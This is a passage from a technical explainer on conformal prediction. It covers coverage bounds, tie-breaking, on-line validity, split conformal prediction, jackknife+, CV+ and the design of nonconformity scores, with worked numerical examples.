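The proof treats the new example the same way as the others, but the shortcut warned against in the previous section does not, because it fits the model to the n labelled examples alone. With the same five numbers, the shortcut measures every distance from the average of the first four. At α = 0.2, it keeps the last number if that number is no farther from the average than the farthest of the first four.

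| Last number | Average of the other four | Distance of the last number | Largest distance among the other four | Does the set contain it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.50 | 7.50 | 6.50 | no |
| 4 | 7.75 | 3.75 | 7.25 | yes |
| 6 | 7.25 | 1.25 | 7.75 | yes |
| 9 | 6.50 | 2.50 | 8.50 | yes |
| 15 | 5.00 | 10.00 | 4.00 | no |

The shortcut misses two of the five numbers, or 40% instead of the promised 20%. It averages only the first four numbers, so the average is shifted towards them but not towards the last one. The full procedure also includes the 1 in the average, which lowers the average, and the 1 stays in the set.

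The shortcut is a score that depends on order, since it ignores whichever example comes last. Angelopoulos and colleagues set an exercise to find an order-dependent score that destroys coverage even for i.i.d. data. An extreme one gives the last example in the dataset a score of 1 and every other example a score of 0. The new example always comes last, so every candidate label has a p-value of 1/(n+1). With n = 4 and α = 0.2, the set is always empty and coverage is zero. Swapping the two scores gives every candidate a p-value of 1, so the set contains every label.

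Neural networks are usually trained on the examples in some sequence, and Angelopoulos and colleagues show that they still meet this condition if the training program draws the sequence at random. Reordering the dataset may change the fitted network in a particular run, but it doesn't change the probability of obtaining any given network. The scores are therefore still exchangeable, provided that all n+1 of them come from the same fitted network.

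The remaining condition is that the data are exchangeable. If the five numbers always arrived in increasing order, the 15 would come last every time and the set would never contain it.

### How far coverage can exceed the promise

A guarantee of at least 90% would be less attractive if the real figure were often 99%, since the sets would then be larger than necessary. Without ties, we can calculate the coverage exactly. The set contains the true label when the new score is among the k smallest of the n+1 scores, where k is (1−α)(n+1) rounded up. Each position is equally likely, so

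P(Y_{n+1} ∈ C(X_{n+1})) = ⌈(1−α)(n+1)⌉ / (n+1) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n+1),

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Angelopoulos and colleagues credit this upper bound to the 2018 paper by Lei and colleagues.

| n | Promised coverage | Actual coverage without ties |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 70% | 4/5 = 80% |
| 10 | 90% | 10/11 ≈ 90.9% |
| 19 | 95% | 19/20 = 95% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 901/1,001 ≈ 90.01% |

The excess comes entirely from rounding, so it is always less than 1/(n+1), however good or poor the model.

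The same calculation explains why the procedure uses n+1 rather than n. With 10 old scores and α = 0.1, the conformal rule sets the threshold at the 10th smallest. The new score is equally likely to fall in any of 11 positions, and 10 of them are below that threshold, so coverage is 10/11, or about 91%. Using n would set the threshold at the 9th smallest. Although 90% of the old scores lie at or below that threshold, coverage for the new score would be only 9/11, or about 82%.

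Ties can raise coverage much further. The p-value counts every score at least as large as the new one, so each tie makes a candidate harder to exclude. Suppose we have 99 labelled examples and a classifier, and we score an example 1 if the classifier gets it wrong and 0 if it gets it right. If the classifier gets 15 of the 100 examples wrong, counting the new example with its true label, then a true label with a score of 1 has a p-value of 0.15. At α = 0.1 that label stays in the set, and coverage is 100%. If the classifier gets only 8 wrong, the p-value is 0.08, the label is excluded, and coverage is 92%. Because the score has only two values, true labels that score 1 are either all included or all excluded, so coverage jumps from 90% with 10 wrong to 100% with 11.

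Angelopoulos and colleagues bound the effect of ties by adding the probability that the new score equals some other score. This can greatly overstate the effect. If 100 scores, including the new one, always form 50 pairs of equal scores, and each pair has a different value, the new score always equals another and the bound allows coverage of 100%. A sharper bound from the same book adds only the expected share of scores that equal the threshold, which is 2% here. Ties are seldom a problem for numerical labels, because two prediction errors are rarely exactly equal.

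### Breaking ties at random

We can remove the excess completely by letting chance decide the borderline cases. Draw a random number U between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and replace the conformal p-value by

p̃(y) = (number of scores greater than S_{n+1} + U × number of scores equal to S_{n+1}) / (n+1).

The second count includes the new example itself, so it is at least 1. The resulting *smoothed* p-value is never larger than the ordinary one, which corresponds to U = 1.

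For the true label, the smoothed p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. We can divide this interval into n+1 equal pieces and assign one to each example, starting with the strangest. Examples with tied scores share a block of neighbouring pieces. The new example belongs to a given block with probability equal to the block's length, and the p-value is a random point in that block, determined by U. The smoothed p-value is therefore at most α with probability exactly α, so coverage is exactly 1−α.

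In the classifier example with 15 errors, the true label has a score of 1 in 15% of cases. Its smoothed p-value is then 0.15 × U, which is at most 0.1 with probability 2/3. The set therefore leaves out the true label in two thirds of those cases, or 10% of all cases, as intended.

The drawback of breaking ties at random is that two people with the same data and model can get different sets. With no labelled examples, the smoothed p-value of every candidate is just U, so at α = 0.05 the method returns every label with probability 95% and an empty set otherwise. Since ordinary coverage without ties is already within 1/(n+1) of the target, random tie-breaking matters mostly for small datasets, scores with few distinct values, and theory.

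### Predicting one label after another

The guarantee so far covers one prediction from one dataset, and Gammerman and Vovk conceded that using a fresh dataset for each prediction is artificial. In practice, a hospital would predict a patient's diagnosis, learn the true one, add the patient to its records, and use the larger dataset for the next patient. Statisticians call this the *on-line* setting. The 101st prediction uses the first 100 examples and the 105th uses the first 104, so they share nearly all their data, and one might expect their errors to be related.

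With random tie-breaking, the errors are independent. Shafer and Vovk call this the most important novelty of conformal prediction. The smallest case has three different numbers in random order, with the number itself as the score, so that larger means stranger. These are the six orderings:

| Order | Is the 2nd number the largest so far? | Is the 3rd number the largest so far? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | yes | yes |
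| 1, 3, 2 | yes | no |
| 2, 1, 3 | no | yes |
| 2, 3, 1 | yes | no |
| 3, 1, 2 | no | no |
| 3, 2, 1 | no | no |

The second number is the largest so far in half of the orderings, and the third number is the largest so far in 1/3 of them. Both happen in one ordering out of six, which is 1/2 × 1/3. Knowing that the third number is the largest so far therefore doesn't change the probability that the second was larger than the first.

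The general argument works backwards in time. The p-value at step 105 depends on the 105th example and on which examples came before it, but not on their order, because the score ignores order. The p-value at step 104 depends on which of the first 104 examples came last. Whatever those 104 examples are, each is equally likely to have come last, so the smoothed p-value at step 104 has the same uniform distribution. Learning the p-value at step 105 doesn't change this. The same reasoning applies to step 103, and so on back to the start.

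Independent errors behave like tosses of a biased coin, so at α = 0.05 the number of errors in 1,000 predictions averages 50, with a standard deviation of about 7, and the share of errors approaches 5% as the predictions continue. Without tie-breaking, the errors need not be independent, but Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman (2009), in *On-line predictive linear regression*, bound their long-run rate by comparing the ordinary method with the smoothed one. The smoothed p-value is never larger than the ordinary one, so whenever the ordinary method makes an error, the smoothed method does too. The ordinary method's long-run error rate is therefore at most α.

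Shafer and Vovk point out that Fisher's intervals for normal data also have independent errors when the data accumulate in this way. Textbooks had long included the corresponding intervals for linear regression, but apparently nobody had noticed that their errors were independent, because the textbook writers were thinking of one prediction per dataset.

The result requires each true label to arrive before the next prediction. If we instead set a threshold once and use it for 1,000 patients, chance variation in that one dataset affects all the predictions, so their errors are no longer independent.

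### Why no other method that ignores order does better

So far we know that conformal prediction is valid. There might be some quite different procedure, equally valid, that gives smaller sets. Shafer and Vovk prove that there isn't one among procedures that meet three requirements:

- The procedure ignores the order of the labelled examples.
- Its coverage is at least 1−ε for every error level ε and every exchangeable distribution.
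- Its sets are nested, so that raising the confidence level never removes a label.

For any such rival, some nonconformity score gives conformal sets that are contained in the rival's sets at every error level.

The first step of the proof is to show that if the rival predicts the label of each of any n+1 examples from the other n, at most ε(n+1) of these predictions can be misses. Suppose the examples are put in a uniformly random order. They are then exchangeable, so the rival must miss the last one with probability at most ε. Since the rival ignores the order of the other examples, whether it misses depends only on which example is last. Each example is last with probability 1/(n+1), so the probability of a miss equals the fraction of the n+1 predictions that are misses, and this fraction is therefore at most ε.

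For a fixed error level ε, we give an example a score of 1 if the rival's set would omit its label and 0 otherwise. If the rival excludes a candidate y, the new example has a score of 1, and by the count at most ε(n+1) examples in the completed dataset have that score. The conformal p-value is then at most ε, so the conformal set also excludes y. If the rival keeps y, the new example's score is 0 and the p-value is 1, so the conformal set also keeps y, and the two sets are identical.

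This score works only for the chosen ε. To cover all levels with a single score, let e_i be the error level at which the rival starts to miss example i, or 1 if it never does, and treat examples with a low e_i as strange. If the rival excludes y at level ε, then the new example has an e_i of at most ε, and so do all the examples at least as strange. Because the sets are nested, the rival misses all of these examples at any level δ above ε. By the count, there are at most δ(n+1) of them. This holds for every δ above ε, so there are at most ε(n+1), and the p-value is again at most ε.

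The conformal sets from this construction can be strictly smaller than the sets it starts with. For example, an analyst who always halves the error level would answer a request for 90% confidence with the 95% conformal set, which is valid but larger than necessary. Halving doesn't change which examples look stranger than others, so if there are no ties, the construction recovers the original p-values and returns the 90% conformal set.

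Angelopoulos and colleagues don't require nesting. They state that any method that ignores the order of the data and is valid without assumptions about the distribution is equivalent to a conformal one. This fits the argument for a single error level, where the sets were identical. Shafer and Vovk's version is more demanding because one score has to work at every level.

The theorem turns a competing method into a score, so anyone without such a method still has to design a good score. It also doesn't cover methods that are valid only under stronger assumptions. Fisher's interval, for example, is valid for normal data but not for every exchangeable distribution, so it can be smaller than a conformal interval when the data are normal.

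### Whether i.i.d. data allow smaller sets

Conformal prediction doesn't use the full strength of the i.i.d. assumption, so it might be wasting information. In several papers from 2025, Vovk examined how much a predictor could gain by using the full assumption.

For infinite sequences, de Finetti's theorem makes exchangeability and the i.i.d. assumption practically equivalent: any test that can reject one can also reject the other. For a fixed number of examples, they can differ greatly. Vovk (2025), in *Exchangeability and randomness for infinite and finite sequences*, considers N observations in which each number from 1 to N occurs once. A shuffled deck of numbered cards always has this property, so such data are consistent with exchangeability. Under the i.i.d. assumption, their probability is at most N!/N^N, which is about 0.6% for N = 7. The assumptions differ even for coin tosses. Exactly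 500 heads in 1,000 i.i.d. tosses has a probability of at most 2.52%, whatever the bias of the coin, but it is certain in a shuffled row of 500 heads and 500 tails, which is exchangeable.

A conformal p-value is never below 1/(n+1), where n is the number of past observations, so a test based on the i.i.d. assumption can sometimes exclude values that a conformal predictor cannot. Suppose the first six observations are six different numbers from 1 to 7, and we want to know whether the seventh will be the missing one. The i.i.d. test can exclude the missing number at an error level of 0.6%, while a conformal predictor cannot exclude any number at a level below 1/7, or about 14%. But if the observations really are i.i.d., the first six are all different with a probability of at most 4.3%. Vovk concludes that the i.i.d. test's advantage matters for prediction only when the data look untypical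 of i.i.d. draws.

A smaller advantage appears on ordinary data. Vovk (2025), in *Inductive randomness predictors*, studies methods that fit a model on one part of the data and use the other m examples for calibration. Call an example odd if the model's error on it is larger than every error on the data used for fitting. Suppose none of the m calibration examples is odd, but the new example would be odd if its label were y. Exchangeability tells us only that, if exactly one of the m+1 examples is odd, it is the last one with probability 1/(m+1). That is the conformal p-value. Under the i.i.d. assumption, it is also somewhat surprising that exactly one example is odd. If each example is odd with probability q, the chance of this exact pattern is

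q(1−q)^m,

which is largest at q = 1/(m+1), where it equals m^m/(m+1)^{m+1}. For large m this is about 0.37/m, smaller than the conformal value by a factor of e ≈ 2.72. With 19 calibration examples, it is 1.9% instead of 5%. If one calibration example is odd as well, the p-value is about 0.84/m, compared with 2/m for the conformal method.

Vovk uses this to show that every split conformal predictor is *inadmissible*, meaning that another valid method never gives larger p-values and sometimes gives smaller ones. The improved method fixes a cut-off for the scores in advance. When the new score is above the cut-off and all the calibration scores are below it, the method replaces the conformal p-value of 1/(m+1) with the smaller number above. Otherwise, it leaves the p-value unchanged.

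This inadmissibility has little practical effect. The improvement changes the prediction set only if α lies between the two p-values, which with 19 calibration examples means error levels from 1.9% up to just under 5%. At those levels the conformal set contains every label, and a user who needs such high confidence would normally collect more data. At α = 0.1 the two methods give the same sets. Vovk leaves open whether some other method of this kind is clearly more useful.

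There are also limits on what any method could gain. Ilia Nouretdinov, Vladimir V'yugin and Gammerman showed in 2003 that conformal prediction loses little under the i.i.d. assumption, but their result contained unspecified constants. Vovk (2025), in *Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction*, makes the constants explicit for classification. Take any predictor that is valid for i.i.d. data and ignores the order of the labelled examples, and let P be its p-value for a false label. For any δ between 0 and 1 that we fix in advance, some conformal predictor gives that label a p-value P′ with

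P′ ≤ (e(K−1)/δ) × G × P^{1−δ},

where K is the number of possible labels and G is an e-value, so it averages at most 1 for i.i.d. data and exceeds 20 at most 5% of the time. If P is very small, P′ is usually small too.

The bound is loose at the error levels people normally use. With two labels and P equal to one in a million, the best choice of δ gives P′ ≤ 0.0001 × G, which is strong evidence against the label. With P = 0.01, it gives only P′ ≤ 0.34 × G, which would not exclude the label at any usual level. So the theorem rules out an enormous advantage for i.i.d. methods, but it doesn't show that a conformal predictor matches them at the 1% error level.

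In *Set and functional prediction*, Vovk (2025) proves a similar result for regression, which holds on average over the false labels rather than for each one. The proof first passes from i.i.d. data to exchangeable data, and this step introduces a factor of e that Vovk shows is unavoidable. Overall, Vovk judges that the difference between the two kinds of prediction is "not huge" and that nobody yet knows whether it can be used in practice.

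## Avoiding a refit for every candidate label

Full conformal prediction refits the model for every candidate label, which makes it slow or impossible to run for numerical labels. Even a grid of 100 candidates for each of 500 new examples takes 50,000 fits. For a few simple models, algebra replaces the refits and gives exactly the same set. For other models, statisticians change the procedure and usually accept wider sets, a weaker guarantee, or both.

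### Exact sets for least squares

In least-squares linear regression, each prediction is a weighted sum of the labels, and the weights depend only on the features. The prediction for example i is therefore a linear function of the candidate label y, a_i + b_i·y. The error on an old example is |Y_i − a_i − b_i·y|, and the error on the new one is |y − a_{n+1} − b_{n+1}·y|, so all n+1 scores have the form |c_i·y + d_i|.

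The weights come from one matrix calculation. If X is the matrix with the features of one example in each of its n+1 rows, the weights are the entries of X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ. The p-value of y depends on how many old examples satisfy

|c_i·y + d_i| ≥ |c_{n+1}·y + d_{n+1}|.

The two sides are normally equal for at most two values of y, so the p-value can change at no more than 2n points. Solving 2n simple equations gives the exact prediction set.

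Shafer and Vovk work this out for the 25 iris plants, this time predicting a plant's petal width from its sepal length. The new plant, with a sepal length of 6.8, has the score |0.805y − 1.345|. This is 0 at about 1.67, close to the prediction of the line fitted to the other 24 plants. Here are five of those plants:

| Sepal length | Petal width | c_i·y + d_i | Values of y for which the plant scores at least as high as the new one |
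|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 0.2 | 0.052y + 0.498 | 0.99 to 2.45 |
| 5.0 | 1.0 | 0.003y + 0.551 | 0.98 to 2.36 |
| 5.9 | 1.5 | 0.096y − 0.603 | 1.05 to 2.16 |
| 5.7 | 1.3 | 0.074y − 0.502 | 1.15 to 2.10 |
| 5.8 | 1.0 | 0.085y − 0.153 | 1.66 to 1.68 |

For the first plant, the limits of the interval solve 0.052y + 0.498 = ±(0.805y − 1.345). At 96% confidence the p-value must exceed 1/25, so a candidate stays if it lies in at least one of the 24 intervals. Together they cover 0.98 to 2.45. Petal widths are recorded to one decimal place, so the 96% set is [1.0, 2.4]. At 92% a candidate must lie in at least two intervals, which gives [1.0, 2.3]. The true width, 1.4, lies in ten of the intervals, so its p-value is 11/25.

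The textbook interval, which assumes normally distributed errors, is [1.0, 2.3] at 96% and [1.1, 2.2] at 92%. The conformal sets are only slightly wider here, even though they don't require that assumption.

Every old plant's inequality holds on an interval because the new plant's coefficient, 0.805, is larger than all the others. If an old plant had a larger coefficient, its inequality would hold outside an interval, and the prediction set could have a gap or extend to infinity.

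The same calculation works for any algorithm whose predictions are linear in the candidate label y. Angelopoulos and colleagues list ridge regression, nearest-neighbour regression and several kernel methods as examples. The predictions of the *lasso*, a form of linear regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, are linear in y only while the set of nonzero coefficients and their signs stay the same. The program therefore has to find the values of y where either changes and solve the inequalities separately on each interval between them.

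### Testing a grid of candidates

For other algorithms, the usual approximation is to test only a finite grid of candidates. If the procedure keeps a grid value, the prediction set also includes the numbers between it and the neighbouring grid values, because the exact boundary is unknown. Angelopoulos and colleagues report that this generally works well but has no distribution-free guarantee. The guarantee is lost because the model trains on exact labels for the old examples but a rounded label for the new one, so it no longer treats them alike.

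*Approximating full conformal prediction* (Bhattacharyya, Zhang and Barber, 2026) describes a version of the grid method that trains on the rounded value of a candidate label y but calculates the error from y itself. If the algorithm memorises its training data, the errors on the original training points are all 0, while the candidate's error is the distance from y to the nearest grid value. The prediction set then contains only the grid values, so it will almost never include a true label measured to many decimal places.

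The remedy is to round all n+1 labels before training and to calculate every error from the exact labels. For the memorising algorithm, each error is then a rounding error, and the new example's error is no more likely to be large than any other. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that this version has coverage of at least 1−α. It is full conformal prediction with a score that includes rounding as its first step. A grid of M values still takes M fits per new example. A coarser grid saves time, but the model learns from less accurate labels and the intervals tend to be wider.

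### Fitting once and calibrating on held-out examples

*Split conformal prediction*, the cheaper variant from 2002, needs only one fit. It is also called inductive conformal prediction, and it works as follows:

1. Divide the labelled examples into a training part and a *calibration set*.
2. Fit the model on the training part only.
3. Calculate the score of each calibration example, such as the size of the model's error.
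4. Take the ⌈(1−α)(n+1)⌉-th smallest of these scores as the threshold, where n now counts only the calibration examples.
5. For a new example, keep every label whose score is at most the threshold.

Suppose a model predicts delivery times, and its errors on 19 calibration deliveries, in minutes and in increasing order, are 0.4, 0.9, 1.1, 1.6, 2.0, 2.3, 2.9, 3.1, 3.8, 4.2, 4.7, 5.0, 5.6, 6.3, 7.1, 7.7, 8.4, 9.6 and 14.2. With α = 0.1, the threshold is the 18th smallest error, 9.6 minutes, since 0.9 × 20 = 18. If the model predicts 32 minutes for a new delivery, the interval runs from 22.4 to 41.6 minutes.

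Without ties, coverage is exactly 18/20, or 90%. The interval would be the same even if the delivery with the largest error had been an hour late. With this score, every interval is 19.2 minutes wide, for easy and difficult deliveries alike. The next section describes scores that let the width vary.

Split conformal prediction looks quite different from the full procedure, but Angelopoulos and colleagues show that it is a special case. Once the training part is fixed, the fitted model f is an ordinary function, and the score is

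s((x, y); D) = |y − f(x)|,

where D contains the calibration examples and the new one. This score doesn't depend on D at all, so it certainly doesn't depend on the order of D. Adding a candidate to D changes none of the other scores, and one threshold serves for every candidate and every new example. The coverage proof in the previous section applies without change.

The proof requires the calibration examples and the new one to be exchangeable once the training part is fixed. This holds if all the labelled examples and the new one are exchangeable and the split doesn't depend on what the examples contain, as with a random split. The training data can also come from a different source, as long as they are independent of the calibration and new examples. The training program may use the order of its examples or anything else about them. A company can therefore calibrate a neural network that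 it bought and can't retrain, whereas full conformal prediction would require retraining it.

Splitting means that each labelled example is used for either training or calibration, but not both. With 200 labelled examples divided in half, the model is trained on 100 and will usually make larger errors than one trained on 200, so the intervals are wider. Keeping more examples for training leaves fewer for calibration, and the threshold then varies more from one calibration set to another. Two analysts who split the same data differently will also get different intervals. These drawbacks are small when there is plenty of data, and split conformal prediction is the version people use most.

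### Leaving out one example or one fold at a time

Cross-validation uses every example for both training and testing. In its leave-one-out form, the *jackknife*, we fit the model n times, each time without one example, and record the error R_i on the example left out. We then fit the model on all n examples and put an interval around its prediction whose half-width is the 1−α quantile of the errors R_i.

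This usually works but has no guarantee, as an artificial counterexample from Angelopoulos and colleagues shows. An algorithm predicts 0 if its training set has an even number of examples and 1 if the number is odd. Suppose every label is 0 and n is odd. Each leave-one-out model trains on an even number of examples and correctly predicts 0, so every R_i is 0. The final model trains on an odd number and predicts 1. The interval contains only 1, so coverage is zero.

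As *Predictive Inference Is Free with the Jackknife+-after-Bootstrap* (2020) explains, the errors are not quite comparable, because the final model always trains on one more example than the leave-one-out models. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *Predictive inference with the jackknife+*, correct this by dropping the final model. Let f_{−i} be the model trained without example i. The *jackknife+* interval runs

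- from the ⌊α(n+1)⌋-th smallest of the numbers f_{−i}(X_{n+1}) − R_i
- to the ⌈(1−α)(n+1)⌉-th smallest of the numbers f_{−i}(X_{n+1}) + R_i,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. In the counterexample, every f_{−i} predicts 0 for the new example, so the interval contains only 0, which is correct.

Czuber's 19 counts, with the average as the model, give a more ordinary case. Without the count of 10, the other 18 average 16.89, which misses the 10 by 6.89. Subtracting and adding this error gives a lower number of 10 and an upper number of 23.78. Leaving out either of the two counts of 22 gives an average of 16.22 and an error of 5.78, so the lower and upper numbers are 10.44 and 22. At α = 0.1, the interval runs from the second-smallest lower number to the second-largest upper number, which is 10.44 to 22. The whole numbers in it are 11 to 22, the same as the full conformal set.

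When n fits are too many, *CV+* divides the examples into K groups, or *folds*, and fits the model K times, each time without one fold. Each example's error comes from the model trained without its fold, and that error is paired with the same model's prediction for the new input. The same formula then gives the interval. With ten folds, CV+ needs ten fits, but each model trains on only 90% of the examples.

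CV+ is closely related to *cross-conformal prediction*, which Vovk proposed in 2015. For each candidate y, this method compares the new example's score with the score of every old example i, computing both with the model trained without i's fold. It drops y if the new example has the larger score in at least (1−α)(n+1) of the n comparisons. The method works with any score, so it also applies to classification. When the score is the size of the error, the cross-conformal set always lies inside the CV+ interval and is often identical to it, but it can have gaps.

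### Why the guarantee falls to 1−2α

Barber and colleagues prove that jackknife+ has coverage of at least 1−2α for exchangeable data if the order of the training examples doesn't affect the algorithm's output. A user who asks for 90% coverage is therefore guaranteed only 80%. The factor of 2 comes from comparing examples under many different models.

If we knew the new example's label, we could take each pair among the n+1 examples, train a model on the others, and compare its errors on the two left out. We call an example *strange* if it has the larger error in at least (1−α)(n+1) of its n comparisons. If the jackknife+ interval misses the true label, the new example must be strange.

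Suppose s examples are strange. Each one fails to have the larger error in at most α(n+1) − 1 of its comparisons. The strange examples form s(s−1)/2 pairs among themselves, and in each pair at least one of the two fails to have the larger error. Therefore

s(s−1)/2 ≤ s × (α(n+1) − 1),

which gives s ≤ 2α(n+1) − 1. Since the examples are exchangeable, each is equally likely to be the new one, so the new example is strange with probability less than 2α.

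In full conformal prediction, a single model scores all n+1 examples, so the scores rank them in one order and at most α(n+1) examples can outrank (1 − α)(n+1) or more others. With a different model for each pair, the comparisons can form cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose there are 100 examples and α = 0.1, and call an example strange if it has the larger error in at least 90 comparisons. Suppose also that 19 of the examples are arranged in a circle, and each has a larger error than the next nine in the circle and all 81 examples outside it. Each of the 19 then has the larger error in 90 comparisons, so all 19 are strange, whereas a single order would allow at most ten.

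Barber and colleagues construct a distribution and an algorithm for which the coverage of jackknife+ is close to 1−2α when n is large, so the factor of 2 cannot be removed in general. The guarantee for CV+ is slightly lower, by at most √(2/n). With 1,000 examples, ten folds and α = 0.1, it is 78.2%.

The *jackknife-minmax*, from the same paper, restores the full 1−α guarantee. It takes the interval from the smallest to the largest of the n predictions for the new example and extends it at both ends by the ⌈(1−α)(n+1)⌉-th smallest error. The resulting intervals always contain those of jackknife+ and are usually wider than they need to be. Alternatively, running jackknife+ at α = 0.05 guarantees 90% coverage and typically gives about 95%.

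Coverage is also near 1 − α if the algorithm is *stable*, meaning that leaving out one example rarely changes its prediction for a new example by much. A method that averages the labels of the k nearest neighbours is stable, because leaving out an example can change the prediction only if it is one of those k, which happens with probability k/n. For this method, Barber and colleagues prove a coverage of at least 1 − α − 4√(k/n). The bound is weak for ordinary sample sizes. With five neighbours, 10,000 examples and α = 0.1, it guarantees 81%, barely more than the 80% guaranteed for every algorithm.

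### Coverage and width in experiments

In practice, jackknife+ usually comes close to its target coverage. Barber and colleagues tested it at a target of 90% on simulated data, fitting least squares to 100 examples with 5 to 200 features. Least squares is very unstable when there are about as many features as training examples. With 100 features, the ordinary jackknife covered only about 50% of the new labels, while jackknife+ stayed at about 90% with intervals only slightly wider.

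Split conformal prediction also kept its 90% coverage throughout. Its intervals were widest at around 50 features rather than 100, since it trained on only 50 examples. Full conformal prediction became uninformative with more than 100 features. Least squares then fits all 101 examples perfectly, whatever the candidate label, so the prediction set contains every number, as with the memorising model. The researchers cut these sets off at the smallest and largest labels in the training data. This common step has little effect on coverage because, under exchangeability, a new label falls outside that range with probability at most 2/(n+1), or about 2% here.

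They also used three real datasets: crime rates in 1,994 communities, comments on 52,397 blog posts, and the use of medical services by 33,005 people. They drew 200 training examples at random from each, fitted ridge regression, random forests and neural networks, and repeated the procedure 20 times. Jackknife, jackknife+, ten-fold CV+ and split conformal prediction all had coverage close to 90%. Jackknife usually gave the narrowest intervals, followed by jackknife+, CV+ and split conformal prediction. The split intervals were sometimes about as narrow as those of jackknife+ and sometimes much wider.

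These results favour jackknife+ for small datasets, and Barber and colleagues also recommend it over the ordinary jackknife. But splitting hurts most when a dataset is as small as 200 examples. Barber and colleagues expect split conformal prediction to do well when the dataset is large and the best model is simple.

Jackknife+ must also keep all n models and evaluate each of them on every new example. Some algorithms avoid most of this work. For example, a random forest averages many decision trees, each trained on a random sample of the data, so the model without example i is the average of the trees whose samples didn't include i.

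### Full conformal sets for larger models

For a large neural network, even ten fits may take too much computation. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 therefore explore ways to approximate the refits in the full procedure with little computation.

One approach trains the network once on the n labelled examples and then, for each candidate, adjusts it with one gradient descent step on the data including that candidate. In Bayesian models, a program can sample parameter values once, then reweight each one by how probable it makes the candidate. Bhattacharyya and colleagues point out that neither shortcut guarantees coverage in general. The model has fully fitted the old examples but only partly adjusted to the new one, so the new example's score tends to be too large.

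They propose a *tournament correction*. For each old example i, the program trains a model without i, then uses the same shortcut to add both i and the new example, and compares their scores. It drops a candidate label if the new example has the larger score in at least (1−α)(n+1) of these comparisons. Each comparison treats its two examples alike, so the counting argument for jackknife+ applies, and coverage is at least 1−2α. If the shortcut adds neither example, the method is leave-one-out cross-conformal prediction. However, the correction generally needs n fits, which removes much of the shortcuts' computational saving for large models.

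Another approach uses *in-context learning*, the ability of a transformer (the type of neural network behind today's language models) to learn a task from examples in its input without further training. In *From predictions to confidence intervals*, Huang, Rossi and colleagues (2025) give the network the labelled examples, the new example and a candidate label for it. One run returns predictions for all n+1 examples, and the program calculates the scores from these. Testing a grid of candidates takes many runs, which a computer can do in parallel, but no refits. Their grid extends below the smallest observed label and above the largest by a quarter of the range between them.

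Huang and colleagues trained small transformers with simplified attention on artificial linear regression problems. They chose these problems because ridge regression provides exact conformal sets for comparison, so the work is a test of the idea rather than a method for large language models. The simplified attention also ignores the order of the examples, as the coverage proof requires. An ordinary language model's output depends on that order, so the program would first have to shuffle all n+1 examples at random. *Optimizing In-Context Learning for Efficient Full Conformal Prediction* (2025) also builds a full conformal method on in-context learning.

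Other work simplifies the calculation. *Conditional validity and a fast approximation formula of full conformal prediction sets* (2025) gives a formula that avoids recalculating the threshold for every candidate. Its guarantee holds for large samples if the score is stable. *Approximate full conformal prediction in an RKHS* (2026) approximates the full conformal sets for kernel methods, which predict from the similarities between examples. *Accelerating Conformal Prediction via Approximate Leave-One-Out* (2026) replaces refits with approximate leave-one-out calculations.

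The table compares the main methods for n labelled examples, K folds and a grid of M candidate labels. For split conformal prediction, n includes both the training and calibration examples.

| Method | Model fits | Guaranteed coverage | Usual coverage | Usual size of the sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, solved exactly | one matrix calculation per new example (least squares) | 1−α | about 1−α, higher if the model overfits | small, but infinite with more features than examples |
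| Full on a grid, only the candidate rounded | M per new example | none | about 1−α | close to the exact set |
| Full on a grid, all labels rounded | M per new example | 1−α | at least about 1−α | wider with a coarse grid |
| Split | 1 | 1−α | about 1−α | often the widest for small n |
| Jackknife | n + 1 | none | about 1−α, much lower if unstable | narrow |
| Jackknife+ | n | 1−2α | about 1−α | slightly wider than jackknife |
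| Jackknife-minmax | n | 1−α | above 1−α | wider than necessary |
| CV+ and cross-conformal | K | about 1−2α | about 1−α or slightly more | usually between jackknife+ and split |
| Tournament correction of a one-step update | n | 1−2α | about 1−α if the update is accurate | close to the full set if the update is accurate |

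## Building a nonconformity score from a prediction model

Any score that treats the examples alike gives the guaranteed coverage, so the choice of score affects only how large the prediction sets are and which inputs get the large ones. In their textbook, Angelopoulos and colleagues call this choice the most important decision in using conformal prediction.

A score ranks the candidate labels for each input from least to most strange. It also ranks labels across inputs, which matters because one threshold applies to all inputs. Squaring every score changes neither ranking, so the prediction sets stay the same. For the same reason, *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) treats 1 − p and −p, where p is a label's estimated probability, as the same score. Dividing each error by a number that depends on the input preserves the ranking for each input but changes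 the ranking across inputs, so some inputs get larger sets and others get smaller ones.

The formulas below are for split conformal prediction, in which the model is already fitted and the calibration set only supplies the threshold q.

### Scores for numerical labels

The *absolute residual* is the score that the previous section used:

s(x, y) = |y − f(x)|, which gives the interval f(x) ± q.

The absolute residual score needs only one model and produces intervals of constant width, which suit data in which the errors are about equally large everywhere. If the size of the errors varies, the intervals are wider than necessary for easy inputs and too narrow for hard ones.

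The *scaled residual* divides the error by σ(x), an estimate of the typical error at x, which usually comes from a second model:

s(x, y) = |y − f(x)| / σ(x), which gives the interval f(x) ± q·σ(x).

The intervals are still symmetric around the prediction, but they widen where the second model expects large errors.

*Conformalized quantile regression* (CQR), which Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019) introduced in a paper of that name, doesn't use a central prediction at all. For 90% coverage, it starts from estimates of the 5% and 95% quantiles of the label at x, lo(x) and hi(x):

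s(x, y) = max(lo(x) − y, y − hi(x)), which gives the interval from lo(x) − q to hi(x) + q.

In conformalized quantile regression (CQR), the score is the distance from the label to the nearer end of the estimated interval, counted as negative when the label is inside. If the estimated intervals contain too few calibration labels, the score threshold q is positive and all the intervals grow, and if they contain more than enough, q is negative and the intervals shrink. CQR suits data whose spread varies with x or whose errors are larger in one direction than the other.

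Quantile regression estimates a quantile by penalizing predictions that are too low differently from those that are too high. For the 95% quantile, the penalty is 0.95 for each minute the prediction is too low and 0.05 for each minute it is too high. Raising the prediction slightly reduces the penalty by 0.95 per minute when the label is above it and increases the penalty by 0.05 per minute when the label is below it. The two effects balance at the 95% quantile, where 5% of the labels are above the prediction.

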